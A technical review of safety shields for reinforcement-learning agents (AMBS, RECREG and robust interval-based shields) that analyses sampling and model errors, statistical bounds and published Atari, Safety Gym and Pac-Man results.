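The cost predictor may fail to recognise a violation that the world model has simulated correctly. If it misses nine out of ten violations, an action with a true risk of 0.10 appears to have a risk of 0.01 and passes about 60% of checks. An accurate predictor can also miss likely violations if it outputs an average cost. A state that is 90% likely to be a violation then gets a cost of 9, which on its own is below the threshold of 9.17. Goodall and Belardinelli prefer costs to a yes-or-no classifier because the network can spread its uncertainty over consecutive states. This helps in some cases,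 since two neighbouring states with a cost of 5 each are enough for the rollout to be classed as unsafe.

Apart from the problem with averages, the critics add error when their estimates are inaccurate. They learn from paths simulated by the world model, so the model's mistakes also affect their estimates. If the model never simulates a certain kind of crash, the estimates don't account for it.

A valid guarantee would have to bound all these errors and add them to the other two. More rollouts reduce none of them.

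### What Theorem 4 establishes

AMBS Theorem 2 requires every learned transition distribution to be close to the true one. Goodall and Belardinelli use Theorem 4 to argue that training DreamerV3 works towards this condition. Let b be the current latent state, b′ the next latent state and s′ the next true state of the game. If the latent state retains everything in the history that bears on the true state, then

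D(P(s′ | b), P̂(s′ | b)) ≤ D(P(b′ | b), P̂(b′ | b))

where D is the total variation distance or a similar measure. A model that predicts the next latent state well therefore predicts the next true state at least as well.

The proof uses the data-processing inequality, which means that losing information cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart. For example, if one loaded die favours 2 and another favours 4, someone who learns only whether each roll is even may be unable to tell the dice apart.

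This is a good reason to train the model on predicting latent states. But neither this argument nor the value of DreamerV3's training loss is enough to determine how large the right-hand side is after training. The relevant part of the loss compares two distributions of the next latent state, one that the network predicts before it receives the next image and one that it computes afterwards. It compares them using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one distribution predicts another. In a random game, this divergence stays above zero even for a perfect model. If the game tosses a fair coin and shows the result on screen, the best prediction still has a divergence of 0.69.

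A small enough divergence would prove that the model is accurate. The 2024 extension of AMBS relies on Pinsker's inequality, which limits the total variation distance to √(K/2) for a divergence of K. To guarantee a distance of at most 0.003 per step, as in the earlier examples, K would have to be at most 0.000018. DreamerV3's training stops reducing the divergence once it falls below 1. At a divergence of 1, Pinsker's inequality allows a distance of up to 0.71.

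The loss is also an average over stored experience, while Theorem 2 needs a bound for every state. A model can have a low average loss and still be wrong about the few states that precede a crash. Finally, nobody has shown that the latent state retains all the relevant information. If it omits the submarine's oxygen level, the theorem does not apply. Goodall and Belardinelli describe minimising the distance "in the hope that" they can use their earlier results.

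### The published settings

The Atari experiments use a risk limit Δ of 0.1, a tolerance ε of 0.09 and 512 rollouts for every game. The implied failure probability δ depends on how much of the tolerance is available for sampling error.

| Tolerance available for sampling error | Errors counted | δ per check, from Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.045, as in Theorem 2 | both directions | 0.25 |
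| 0.045 | underestimated risk only | 0.13 |
| 0.067 | underestimated risk only | 0.01 |
| 0.09, with no room for model error | both directions | 0.0005 |

The appendix lists δ as 0.01 and refers to a bound similar to that of Theorem 2 which counts only underestimated risk. With that bound, dividing the tolerance as Theorem 2 does gives a δ of 0.13. A δ of 0.01 is correct if sampling error may use up to 0.067 of the tolerance, which leaves 0.023 for model error. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, the predecessor of AMBS, uses the same tolerance and number of rollouts but gives δ as roughly 0.1. If δ is 0.25 per check, a union bound on the probability of at least one failure reaches 1 after four checks.

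All of these values greatly overstate the sampling error. The shield accepts an action only if the estimated risk is at most 0.01, so no more than 5 of the 512 rollouts may be unsafe. With 5 unsafe rollouts, the one-sided Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the risk in the learned model is about 0.02 at 95% confidence and below 0.03 at 99%.

The binomial distribution also gives the probability of a false acceptance directly. Suppose the true risk is 0.10 and the learned model estimates it as 0.055. This error uses up the half of the tolerance that Theorem 2 reserves for model error. The probability of 5 or fewer unsafe rollouts is then about 6 in 100 million, whereas Hoeffding's inequality only guarantees that it is at most 0.13.

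After an acceptance, sampling uncertainty takes up about 0.02 of the 0.10 risk limit, which leaves 0.08 for errors in the world model, the cost predictor and the critics. The shield's settings keep sampling error small but do not control these other errors. If the transition probabilities were the only source of error, the world model would have to be accurate to about 0.0027 per step over 30 steps. The experiments do not measure this accuracy. If the world model gives a risk of 0.005 to an action whose true risk is 0.20, the shield accepts the action in about 95% of checks.

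Subtracting the large tolerance from the risk limit makes the shield cautious. With these settings, it accepts only estimates of up to 0.01. This is sensible when the model's accuracy is unknown, but it does not by itself bound the error. The predecessor paper also considers adding the tolerance to the limit, so that the shield would rarely block a safe action. Here, that shield would accept estimates of up to 0.19.

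### The Atari results of 2023

The predecessor, from April 2023, used the older DreamerV2 and proved bounds only for rollouts in the true environment. It was tested on two games, with one training run per method. Shielding reduced violations from 11,726 to 8,579 in Assault and from 15,697 to 4,889 in Seaquest. The best score rose in Assault but fell in Seaquest.

Goodall and Belardinelli tested AMBS on five games. Each agent trained for 10 million interactions, again with a single random seed because computing resources were limited. The safety rules came from experts and forbade, for example, crashing the car in Enduro and losing energy or a life in KungFuMaster. The last column of the table is the AMBS total converted to an average per 30 steps.

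| Game | Violations, DreamerV3 alone | Violations, AMBS | Change | AMBS violations per 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KungFuMaster | 427,476 | 10,936 | −97% | 0.03 |
| DoubleDunk | 877,499 | 66,248 | −92% | 0.20 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 40,147 | −45% | 0.12 |
| Assault | 18,745 | 12,638 | −33% | 0.04 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 132,147 | −21% | 0.40 |

AMBS had fewer violations than plain DreamerV3 in every game. It also had fewer than a version of DreamerV3 that penalises violations during training, which did worse than plain DreamerV3 in KungFuMaster and Enduro. The 39-fold reduction in KungFuMaster is unlikely to come from a lucky seed, but the 21% reduction in Enduro might, since a single run does not show how much the totals vary. Two older algorithms with no safety mechanism, Rainbow and IQN, had fewer violations in Enduro than AMBS did, and Goodall and Belardinelli say the reason is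 not clear.

The average of 0.40 violations per 30 steps in Enduro cannot be compared directly with the 0.10 risk limit, because several violations can fall within the same 30 steps and the total includes early training and all the steps under the backup policy. A direct test would count how often an accepted action was followed by a violation within 30 steps under the task policy. The published totals do not allow this calculation.

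The results also don't show which part of AMBS prevented the violations. AMBS adds a cost predictor, two critics, a backup policy and a statistical check to DreamerV3, and the experiments do not vary them separately. A cruder check with the same backup policy might have worked just as well.

AMBS matched or nearly matched plain DreamerV3's best score in two games and exceeded it in the other three. In Seaquest, the best score rose from 4,860 with DreamerV3 to 145,550 with AMBS. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest this happened because safe play and high scores go together in these games, and warn that this may not be true elsewhere.

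### Continuous control

In 2024, Goodall and Belardinelli tested AMBS in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks in which the fastest route often leads through a forbidden area. They point out that the original method implicitly assumed that the highest-reward policy was also safe, which is clearly false in Safety Gym.

The robots' positions and movements are continuous, so there are infinitely many states. The theorem on rollouts in the true environment still holds unchanged, because each rollout is still either safe or unsafe. For rollouts in a learned model, the paper uses Pinsker's inequality to derive the same sample size. This again requires a sufficiently accurate model, and nobody can check the accuracy state by state in a continuous space.

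To reduce conflict between the task policy and the shield, the paper tests three ways of giving the task policy information about safety. The simplest adds a penalty based on predicted costs. The second builds on an earlier method called Probabilistic Logic Shielding, and the third uses counterexamples, a tool from model checking. Goodall and Belardinelli report far fewer violations than with other safety-aware algorithms, and more stable training with the two more elaborate penalties. The penalties change the task policy, so they can reduce dangerous proposals even if the shield's estimates don't improve.

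### RECREG with a world model

RECREG's theorems cover environments small enough to represent in tables. Goodall and Belardinelli also describe a version for larger problems, which uses DreamerV3 to simulate the proposed action and then the backup policy. They claim safety guarantees for this version "under correct model calibration". Like the condition in AMBS, this requires a sufficiently accurate model but provides no measurement of its accuracy.

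Unlike AMBS, the deep version estimates risk by averaging the highest predicted cost along each rollout. In the published pseudocode, costs run from 0 to 1, so a rollout whose most dangerous state has a predicted cost of 0.3 adds 0.3 to the total instead of counting as safe. This preserves some of the cost predictor's uncertainty, which AMBS loses when it applies its threshold. RECREG can also simulate the full horizon of 30 or 50 steps without a critic. An optional critic term compares the critic's value with a similar threshold, which would bring back the problem with averages.

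RECREG's pseudocode compares the estimate with the risk limit, which is 0.01 in the experiments, without subtracting a tolerance. An action whose risk is just above the limit therefore passes about half of the checks, even if the world model is perfect. The rule in RECREG's theory would prevent this because it subtracts the tolerance first. AMBS also uses a threshold of 0.01 but derives it from a limit of 0.10.

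The experiments on Seaquest use two safety rules and five random seeds. One rule forbids running out of oxygen, getting hit, or surfacing without a diver. The other requires the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. In the real game, an automaton counts these steps. The rollouts do not include the automaton, so the latent state has to carry the count, even though the screen does not show it. If the count in the latent state is off by a few steps, an error that cannot occur in the tabular version, the rollouts may place the violation too late or miss it.

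RECREG earned higher returns than AMBS and a penalty-based version of DreamerV3 under both rules, with a low rate of violations. Under the first rule, DreamerV3 also had a low violation rate without any safety method, which Goodall and Belardinelli attribute to the rule closely matching good play. The result for that rule is therefore weak evidence of the shield's effect. The 30-step rule tests the shield better, because ordinary play gives no reason to keep to such a deadline.

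They also ran the deep version on three Safety-Gym navigation tasks, two with a simple vehicle and one with a car that has two independently driven wheels. They report that, across both benchmarks, RECREG reliably reduced violations and achieved good returns compared with similar methods based on DreamerV3. Five seeds make this stronger evidence than the single runs of 2023. The results measure how often these agents broke the rules and do not establish that the estimated risks were correct.

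### What conditional bounds offer an operator

Goodall and Belardinelli stress that their theorems let operators choose settings to suit their own safety requirements. This is right for the number of rollouts, since an operator who wants δ = 0.01 under Theorem 2 can calculate that 512 rollouts are too few and 1,309 are enough. The theorems also show how much more accurate the model has to be for a longer check.

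The operator chooses the risk limit, the tolerance, the horizon and the number of rollouts, but the model's accuracy depends on the training and on the game. Suppose two operators choose identical settings. One has a model with an error of at most 0.001 per step, which can change the 30-step risk by no more than 0.03. The other has a model with an error of up to 0.02 per step, which can change it by as much as 0.45. The formula gives both operators the same δ, but Theorem 2 applies only to the first.

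Setting ε = 0.09 leaves a margin for model error but does not show that the actual error falls within it. The settings require an error of at most 0.0027 per step, and the Atari experiments do not provide the model's exact error for comparison. Goodall and Belardinelli list testing their theory in small tabular environments as important future work, since researchers know the true transition probabilities there and can calculate the model's error exactly.

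## Shields that avoid or bound one of the errors

A shield can avoid sampling error by calculating the risk exactly instead of simulating it, or bound model error by putting intervals around the learned probabilities. If engineers already trust a simulator, the shield can sample from that instead of learning a model. It can also learn the risk of each action directly from experience, without a model or rollouts.

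### Exact checking of a learned model

The first option is to count transitions, treat the resulting frequencies as the true probabilities and run an exact model checker on them. *Automata Learning Meets Shielding* (Tappler, Pranger and colleagues, 2022) does this repeatedly. It learns an MDP from recorded runs, computes a shield from it and lets the shielded agent collect more runs for the next round. The learning algorithm also infers the model's states by merging histories that seem to continue in the same way. A wrong merge can hide a danger that exists after only one of the merged histories.

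Such a shield has no sampling error, but it can still make the mistake from the earlier example, in which a robot with a true h of 0.004 fell only three times in 1,000 steps and the shield let it walk. More data make this mistake rarer. With a risk limit of 0.10, the shield wrongly accepts this robot in 43% of trials of 1,000 steps, 24% of trials of 10,000 steps and about 0.6% of trials of 100,000 steps. But the shield outputs a single number in all three cases, so the operator can't tell how much data it is based on.

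### Intervals instead of estimates

A robust MDP keeps the uncertainty in the model. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compute a Clopper-Pearson interval for every transition probability and divide the total failure probability among the intervals. The robust MDP contains every transition model whose probabilities all lie within their intervals. The real environment is one of these models with the chosen confidence, which is 95% in their experiments.

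The shield then calculates the risk using the worst probabilities the intervals allow. At each step, it gives every next state its lowest possible probability, then assigns the remaining probability to the most dangerous states first. In the following example, a drone moves past a building.

| Next state | Risk from there | Estimated probability | Interval | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free cell | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.85 |
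| Cell nearer the building | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Building | 1 | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.05 |

The move has a risk of 0.062 under the estimated probabilities and 0.087 in the worst case. Robust value iteration repeats this calculation backwards from the unsafe states, choosing the action with the lowest worst-case risk at each state. It uses no random numbers, so it adds no sampling error. If the intervals contain the true probabilities, the true risk cannot be higher than the calculated risk.

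For the robot with three falls in 1,000 steps, the 95% interval for h runs from 0.0006 to 0.0087, which puts the 30-step risk between 0.018 and 0.23. A robust shield compares the upper bound, 0.23, with the limit of 0.10 and stops the robot, so it avoids the false acceptance.

It also stops many robots that are safe enough. A robot with h = 0.003 meets the limit, but it typically takes about 53,000 steps, including some 160 falls, before the interval is narrow enough to show this. With h = 0.002, about 6,000 steps are enough. The amount of data needed therefore depends mostly on how close an action is to the limit.

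Separate intervals add further caution. Suppose the robot crosses 30 floor tiles, and the data show three falls in 1,000 steps on each tile. Dividing a failure probability of 0.05 among the 30 intervals allows h to be as high as 0.013 on every tile, which gives a worst-case risk of about 0.33. The data are very unlikely to understate the danger on all 30 tiles at once, but the robust MDP allows for this because its adversary chooses the probabilities for each tile separately. A single bound on the total risk, computed from all 90 falls together, would be about 0.11.

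### Knowing which transitions are possible

An interval for the probability of a transition that has never occurred still has an upper end above zero. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) shows how much this matters. Its method simulates the system to count transitions, then uses the counts to bound the reachability probability. The bounds are "probably approximately correct" (PAC), which here means that the true value lies between them with a chosen probability. Their accuracy depends on the transition intervals because the method does not count how many simulated paths end badly.

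The method computes a lower bound on the probability of each successor it has observed. These bounds add up to less than 1. If the set of possible successors is unknown, the method must treat the remaining probability as leading directly to an unsafe state. If it has observed all the successors, it can assign the remaining probability to the most dangerous one.

Suppose an action has led to the same state all 1,000 times it was tried, and the risk from that state is 0.02. With a failure probability of 0.01, Hoeffding's inequality gives this transition a probability of at least 0.952. The upper bound on the action's risk is 0.02 if there are no other successors, but 0.952 × 0.02 + 0.048 = 0.067 if there may be others, because the remaining 0.048 could lead to a state with risk 1. Over 30 such steps, that 0.048 alone would raise the worst-case risk to 0.77.

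Ashok and colleagues ran both versions on 16 benchmarks for up to 30 minutes each. One version was given the number of successors for each action, and the other was given only a minimum transition probability, p_min. The table lists the final interval width for five of the benchmarks, where a width of 1 means that the interval gives no information.

| Benchmark | States | Width, number of successors known | Width, only p_min known |
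|---|---|---|---|
| consensus | 272 | 0.009 | 0.17 |
| pacman | 498 | 0.0006 | 0.009 |
| zeroconf | 670 | 0.00007 | 0.059 |
| philosophers-3 | 956 | 0 | 1 |
| wlan-0 | 2,954 | 0 | 0.87 |

All 16 intervals were narrower than 0.1 when the number of successors was known, but only six were when just p_min was known, and five still had a width of 1. The simulations concentrate on the actions that currently look most relevant, so the method does not always need to explore the whole model. On a benchmark with 27,766 states, it found the answer after exploring 7% of them.

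Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also test their shield with and without a known transition graph. Without one, they use p_min to rule out unseen successors, with the same test as Meggendorfer and colleagues, and must divide the failure probability among all conceivable transitions. A grid with 225 states and five actions has 253,125 of these, while a known graph with at most five successors per action has no more than 5,625. Dividing among more transitions increases the visits a never-observed transition needs to reach the same upper bound by only about 31%. Most of the disadvantage of not knowing the graph comes from the unassigned probability.

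An engineer often knows which transitions are possible without knowing their probabilities. For example, an engineer who doesn't know how the wind affects a drone still knows that the drone can't jump across the grid in one step. But if the engineer leaves out a transition that exists, the intervals exclude the real environment and the guarantee no longer applies.

### What the robust guarantee covers

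The robust shield limits the risk over the whole run, without a horizon. It extends ProbShield, from *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which makes the remaining risk part of the state. The agent starts with a risk budget equal to the limit. With each action, it assigns a budget to every possible next state, and the worst-case average of these budgets must not exceed the current budget.

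The drone's move has a worst-case risk of 0.087, so a current budget of 0.10 leaves 0.013 unused. The implementation raises the budgets of all next states by the same amount until none of the unused budget is left. The free cell then gets a budget of 0.034, and the cell nearer the building gets 0.214.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield permits is safe in every model within the intervals, and that the best permitted policy earns almost as much reward as any policy that is safe in all these models. These results are consistent with Heck and colleagues' proof that no shield can enforce a probabilistic limit and still allow every safe policy, because here the agent announces how it will divide the risk. In the example with two rooms, the agent can reserve the risk for one room before the coin toss, so the shield doesn't rely on a guess about how the risk will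 be divided.

As with any fixed model, the failure probability of the data counts only once for the entire run, and the method uses no rollouts that would add to it. The guarantee applies both while the agent learns its task and afterwards.

The safety guarantee doesn't cover data collection. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume a simulator that can sample any action in any state, and they draw between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state-action pair. At 20,000, a Pac-Man model with 4,624 states requires 92 million samples for each action available in a state. Collecting those samples on a real robot would cause many accidents.

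### Robust shields compared with point estimates

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compare four shields in six environments. One shield uses the true probabilities, one uses observed frequencies as point estimates, and two use intervals, one with a known graph and one without. The environments are two versions each of Pac-Man, a grid with bombs, and a media-streaming task in which the agent must keep a data buffer from running empty.

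Both robust shields met the required safety level in every environment where they could run. The point-estimate shield often fell short of that level with small and moderate samples, although it frequently earned high rewards, for instance in Pac-Man. As the number of samples grew, the robust shields' rewards approached those of the shield with full knowledge.

With too few samples, the robust shields sometimes could not run. In a Pac-Man version where the player's moves can also go wrong, even the safest policy had a worst-case risk above the limit, so no valid shield existed. The operator finds this out before the agent starts acting.

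The experiments are a weak test of the safety level. Each measurement uses 15 evaluation episodes for each of three random seeds. Even if all 45 episodes are safe, the 95% upper bound on the average violation probability is 0.064, which is above the limit of 0.05 in the standard Pac-Man game. One version of the bomb grid has a limit of 0.01, and confirming that with 95% confidence takes 299 episodes without a violation. Four of the six environments have a limit of 0.5, which is much easier to test.

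In one of the media-streaming tasks, the safety rule only restricts how often the agent may choose the faster action. The agent controls this completely, so the task barely tests the effect of errors in the learned probabilities. The second version adds a danger level that rises and falls at random. The main support for robust shields is therefore the proof. The experiments add evidence that point estimates fail in practice and that the extra caution reduces reward only slightly once there are enough samples.

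### Learning the intervals while the agent explores

Brorholt and colleagues study how to collect data safely. They assume a known graph but no simulator that can start from any state, so the agent has to gather its data by acting. The shield starts cautious and becomes less cautious as the intervals narrow.

Their default estimator uses linearly updating intervals. Each transition starts with a wide interval that counts as a small number of imaginary observations, ten in the simplest case. Real observations then move both ends towards the observed frequency. These intervals narrow faster than Hoeffding intervals but have no PAC guarantee, as Brorholt and colleagues state.

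The interval's width shrinks in proportion to 1/v, where v is the number of visits, while the typical error of the observed frequency shrinks only in proportion to 1/√v. For example, an interval that starts out covering almost everything from 0 to 1 has a width of about 0.001 after 10,000 visits. For an outcome with probability 0.5, the observed frequency then has a standard deviation of 0.005, so the interval contains the true probability only about 9% of the time. Such a shield is "robust" in the sense that it uses the worst case within its intervals, but the true probability may well lie outside them.

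The team ran each configuration 100 times in five environments. They computed the final policies' violation probabilities with a model checker on the true MDP, which is far more precise than counting violations over a few episodes. The table shows results for the default shield, with a limit of 0.05 per check and a horizon of 100 steps.

| Environment | States | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
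| Aircraft avoiding another plane | 1,665 | 14.89 | 8.3% |
| Ant walking around a predator | 400 | 5.27 | 4.5% |
| Grid with sinkholes | 400 | 57.05 | 3.6% |
| Choice between two roads | 202 | 5.12 | 0.0% |
| Checkpoints near a gravity well | 2,000 | 8.27 | 3.9% |

The aircraft exceeded 5% because its shield rarely found actions within the limit and usually permitted the safest available actions instead. The other aircraft changes altitude at random, so its behaviour takes more data to learn than that of a fixed obstacle.

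In the gravity environment, the agent earned less with the adaptive shield, which did not know the true probabilities, than with a shield that did. Without a shield, the agent earned 30.35 but ended up in an unsafe state in 99.2% of episodes. The shield that knew the probabilities reduced this to 4.5%, and the agent still earned 19.86. With the adaptive shield, the agent was about as safe but earned only 8.27. Lengthening the adaptive shield's horizon from 6 to 200 steps reduced unsafe episodes from 47.1% to 1.5%, but also reduced the reward from 24.61 to 1.24.

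More frequent updates did not reliably help. In the aircraft environment, 12.9% of episodes were unsafe when the shield updated every 250 episodes, and 7.0% when it updated every 2,000. In the sinkhole grid, updating every 250 episodes raised the reward from 57.93 to 78.71 but also raised the share of unsafe episodes from 3.6% to 5.4%.

To keep the shield from blocking harmless actions forever for lack of data, Brorholt and colleagues let the agent take a random action 5% of the time during training, whether or not the shield permits it. When they restricted these random actions to permitted ones, the agent missed better routes in the ant and gravity environments. Their method reduces the risk of collecting data, but no guarantee from the shield's intervals would cover the unchecked actions, about five in every 100 steps.

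### Sampling a trusted simulator

Some systems have a good simulator but too many states to list. A walking robot's simulator, for example, may track dozens of continuous joint angles and speeds. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Statistical Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, Li and Xu, 2021) uses sampled runs to check whether the backup policy could keep such a system safe. If the simulator is correct, sampling error is the only error in the estimate.

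The drawback is that the shield has to run new rollouts at every decision. A check with 18,400 rollouts of 30 steps takes up to 552,000 simulated steps. Sampling each of four actions 20,000 times in every state of the 4,624-state Pac-Man model takes about 370 million steps, as many as about 670 checks. For an agent that makes thousands of decisions, building the table once takes less computation, if the states fit in one.

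A trusted simulator can still be wrong. If it gives the robot h = 0.002 when the true value is 0.004, the simulated 30-step risk is 0.058 instead of 0.113. Checking the simulator against reality again requires real data. In a trial of 1,000 real steps, this robot has a 24% chance of falling at most twice, a result that would seem to agree well with the simulator. In the experiments by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, the robust shield also depends on the simulator's accuracy, because its intervals describe the simulator that supplied the samples.

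### Learning the risk directly

RECREG's ModelFree mode uses neither a model nor rollouts. It learns a safety critic, which is a table with an estimated risk for each state and action. Let q_k(s, a) be the estimated probability of becoming unsafe within k steps if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the backup policy. After each real transition from s to s′, the shield updates the estimate for every k:

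q_k(s, a) ← (1 − α) · q_k(s, a) + α · target

Here α is the learning rate. The target is 1 if s′ is unsafe. Otherwise, it is the current value of q_{k−1} for s′ and the action the backup policy would take there. The risk is zero when no steps are left. The shield permits an action if its n-step risk estimate is within the step budget, and checking this takes a single look-up.

This removes the computation needed for rollouts but not the uncertainty in the data. If the table starts at zero, the estimated risk of walking stays at zero until the first fall, as it did with plain counting.

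A constant learning rate gives poor estimates for rare events. With α = 0.1, one fall raises the robot's one-step estimate from about 0 to 0.1, and 44 safe steps then bring it down to 0.001. Because the estimate jumps after each fall and then decays, it is rarely close to the true value of 0.003. The convergence proof requires a learning rate that shrinks over time, which avoids this problem.

The starting values also determine what the agent can learn. If the table starts at zero, the shield permits everything at first. If it starts at one, the shield blocks walking, so the robot never gathers the data that would lower the estimate.

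Goodall and Belardinelli prove in their Theorem 3 that the learned values of all three RECREG modes converge, and that the deployed policy then meets the safety constraint with probability 1. For the learned modes, this result holds in the limit of infinite training. The proof shows that the shield's checks eventually stop being wrong, but not when, and the operator has no way to measure whether that point has passed. The proof also requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, which conflicts with a shield that blocks some actions. The ModelBased mode has a known number of visits after which its guarantee applies, but the ModelFree mode does not.

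A critic is also less flexible than a model when the backup policy changes. A model-based shield can immediately calculate the new risk from its existing counts, while a critic has to learn it from further experience. The critic is also larger in the environment with 100 states, four actions and a 30-step horizon, where it needs 12,000 entries, compared with 1,600 counts for a model with four successors per action.

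### RECREG in small environments

Goodall and Belardinelli tested RECREG in grid worlds, Pac-Man games and control tasks, with ten random seeds each. They compared it with seven other methods, including Recovery RL and several that treat safety as a limit on average cost. Both tested modes of RECREG reached the required safety probability in almost all environments. The exceptions were mostly in larger state spaces, where estimating the risk and exploring are harder. The other methods were less consistent, and those that met the safety requirement often earned less reward.

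These figures cover only the last 100 episodes of training, when the agents had almost finished learning. They don't count violations that occurred earlier, while the model or critic was still inaccurate.

A second experiment removes both errors. RECREG's Exact mode and ProbShield both know the true transition probabilities and calculate risks exactly.

| Environment | Risk limit | RECREG return | RECREG violations | ProbShield return | ProbShield violations |
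|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MediaStreaming | 0.04 | −21.4 | 0.049 | −26.0 | 0.010 |
| BridgeCrossing | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.000 | 0.93 | 0.022 |
| ColourBombV2 | 0.01 | 26.3 | 0.003 | 19.0 | 0.015 |
| MiniPacman | 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.003 | 0.966 | 0.007 |

Each method exceeded the limit in one environment, by no more than the reported margins of 0.009 and 0.006. Goodall and Belardinelli consider the constraint met within measurement error.

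RECREG earned more reward in all four environments, although ProbShield's way of dividing risk allows almost every safe policy in theory. In MediaStreaming, ProbShield's agent used only a quarter of the risk it was allowed, which fits Goodall and Belardinelli's explanation that the extra choices make learning harder. Permitting the best policy therefore helps little if the agent can't find it. These differences don't come from estimation, but they are large enough to matter when comparing shields that rely on estimates.

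### What each design costs

| Design | Real data | Computation | State space | Blocked actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact check of point estimates | works with any amount, but guarantees nothing | one calculation per model update | has to be listed | few, and sometimes too few |
| Exact check of intervals | many visits to every relevant action | one somewhat longer calculation per update | has to be listed | many until the intervals narrow |
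| Rollouts in a trusted simulator | only to validate the simulator | thousands of rollouts per decision | can be huge or continuous | mainly those near the limit |
| Learned safety critic | many visits, with no stated number | one look-up per decision and one update per step | one entry per state, action and step | depends on the starting values |

Leaving out features that don't affect safety makes exact methods practical for some large problems, as it did in Jansen and colleagues' Pac-Man game. Leaving out the fill level of the data buffer, which doesn't affect safety, shrinks the second media-streaming task of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues from 44,440 states to 2,222.

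### Is exact computation always preferable when it is feasible?

For a fixed model, policy and horizon, exact methods are almost always preferable to rollouts. Rollouts estimate a number that the exact method calculates, so they can only add error. Exact methods also handle rare events without difficulty and can find the safest policy directly, while using rollouts requires a search. They are also the natural way to use probability intervals. A rollout needs one specific probability for each transition, so the worst-case probabilities would have to be found before they could be simulated.

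In small models, exact checking also takes less computation than statistical checking. With 100 states, four actions, four successors per action and 30 steps, calculating the risk of every action in every state takes 48,000 multiplications. A single statistical check with 1,309 rollouts takes up to 39,270 simulated steps and covers only one action in one state. The shield can also limit the exact calculation to reachable states. On a grid, an agent can reach at most 41 cells in four steps.

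The claim fails when exact computation is feasible only because someone has simplified the model. Suppose 95% of a floor is carpet, where the robot's h is 0.001, and 5% is ice, where it is 0.03. A model that treats the whole floor as one surface has an average h of 0.00245 and an exact 30-step risk of 0.071. With a limit of 0.10, the shield lets the robot walk anywhere. On a large patch of ice, the true risk is 0.60, so the simplified model is off by about 0.53. A detailed simulator with 500 rollouts would estimate the risk there with a standard deviation of only 0.022, easily accurate enough for the shield to stop the robot.

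Rollouts can also have a time advantage. Brorholt and colleagues name model estimation and the shield update as the most computationally demanding parts of their method, so they update only occasionally, and the shield uses old data in between. Rollouts start from the current state and can use the latest counts at once, so a shield can learn from an accident at the next step. This advantage matters mainly in large models, since recalculating a small one takes little time.

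The operator needs a bound on the model error with or without rollouts. If the states can be listed, the best way to get one is to calculate exactly with intervals. Otherwise, a detailed simulator with a sound sampling method is better than an exact answer from a model that leaves out the ice.
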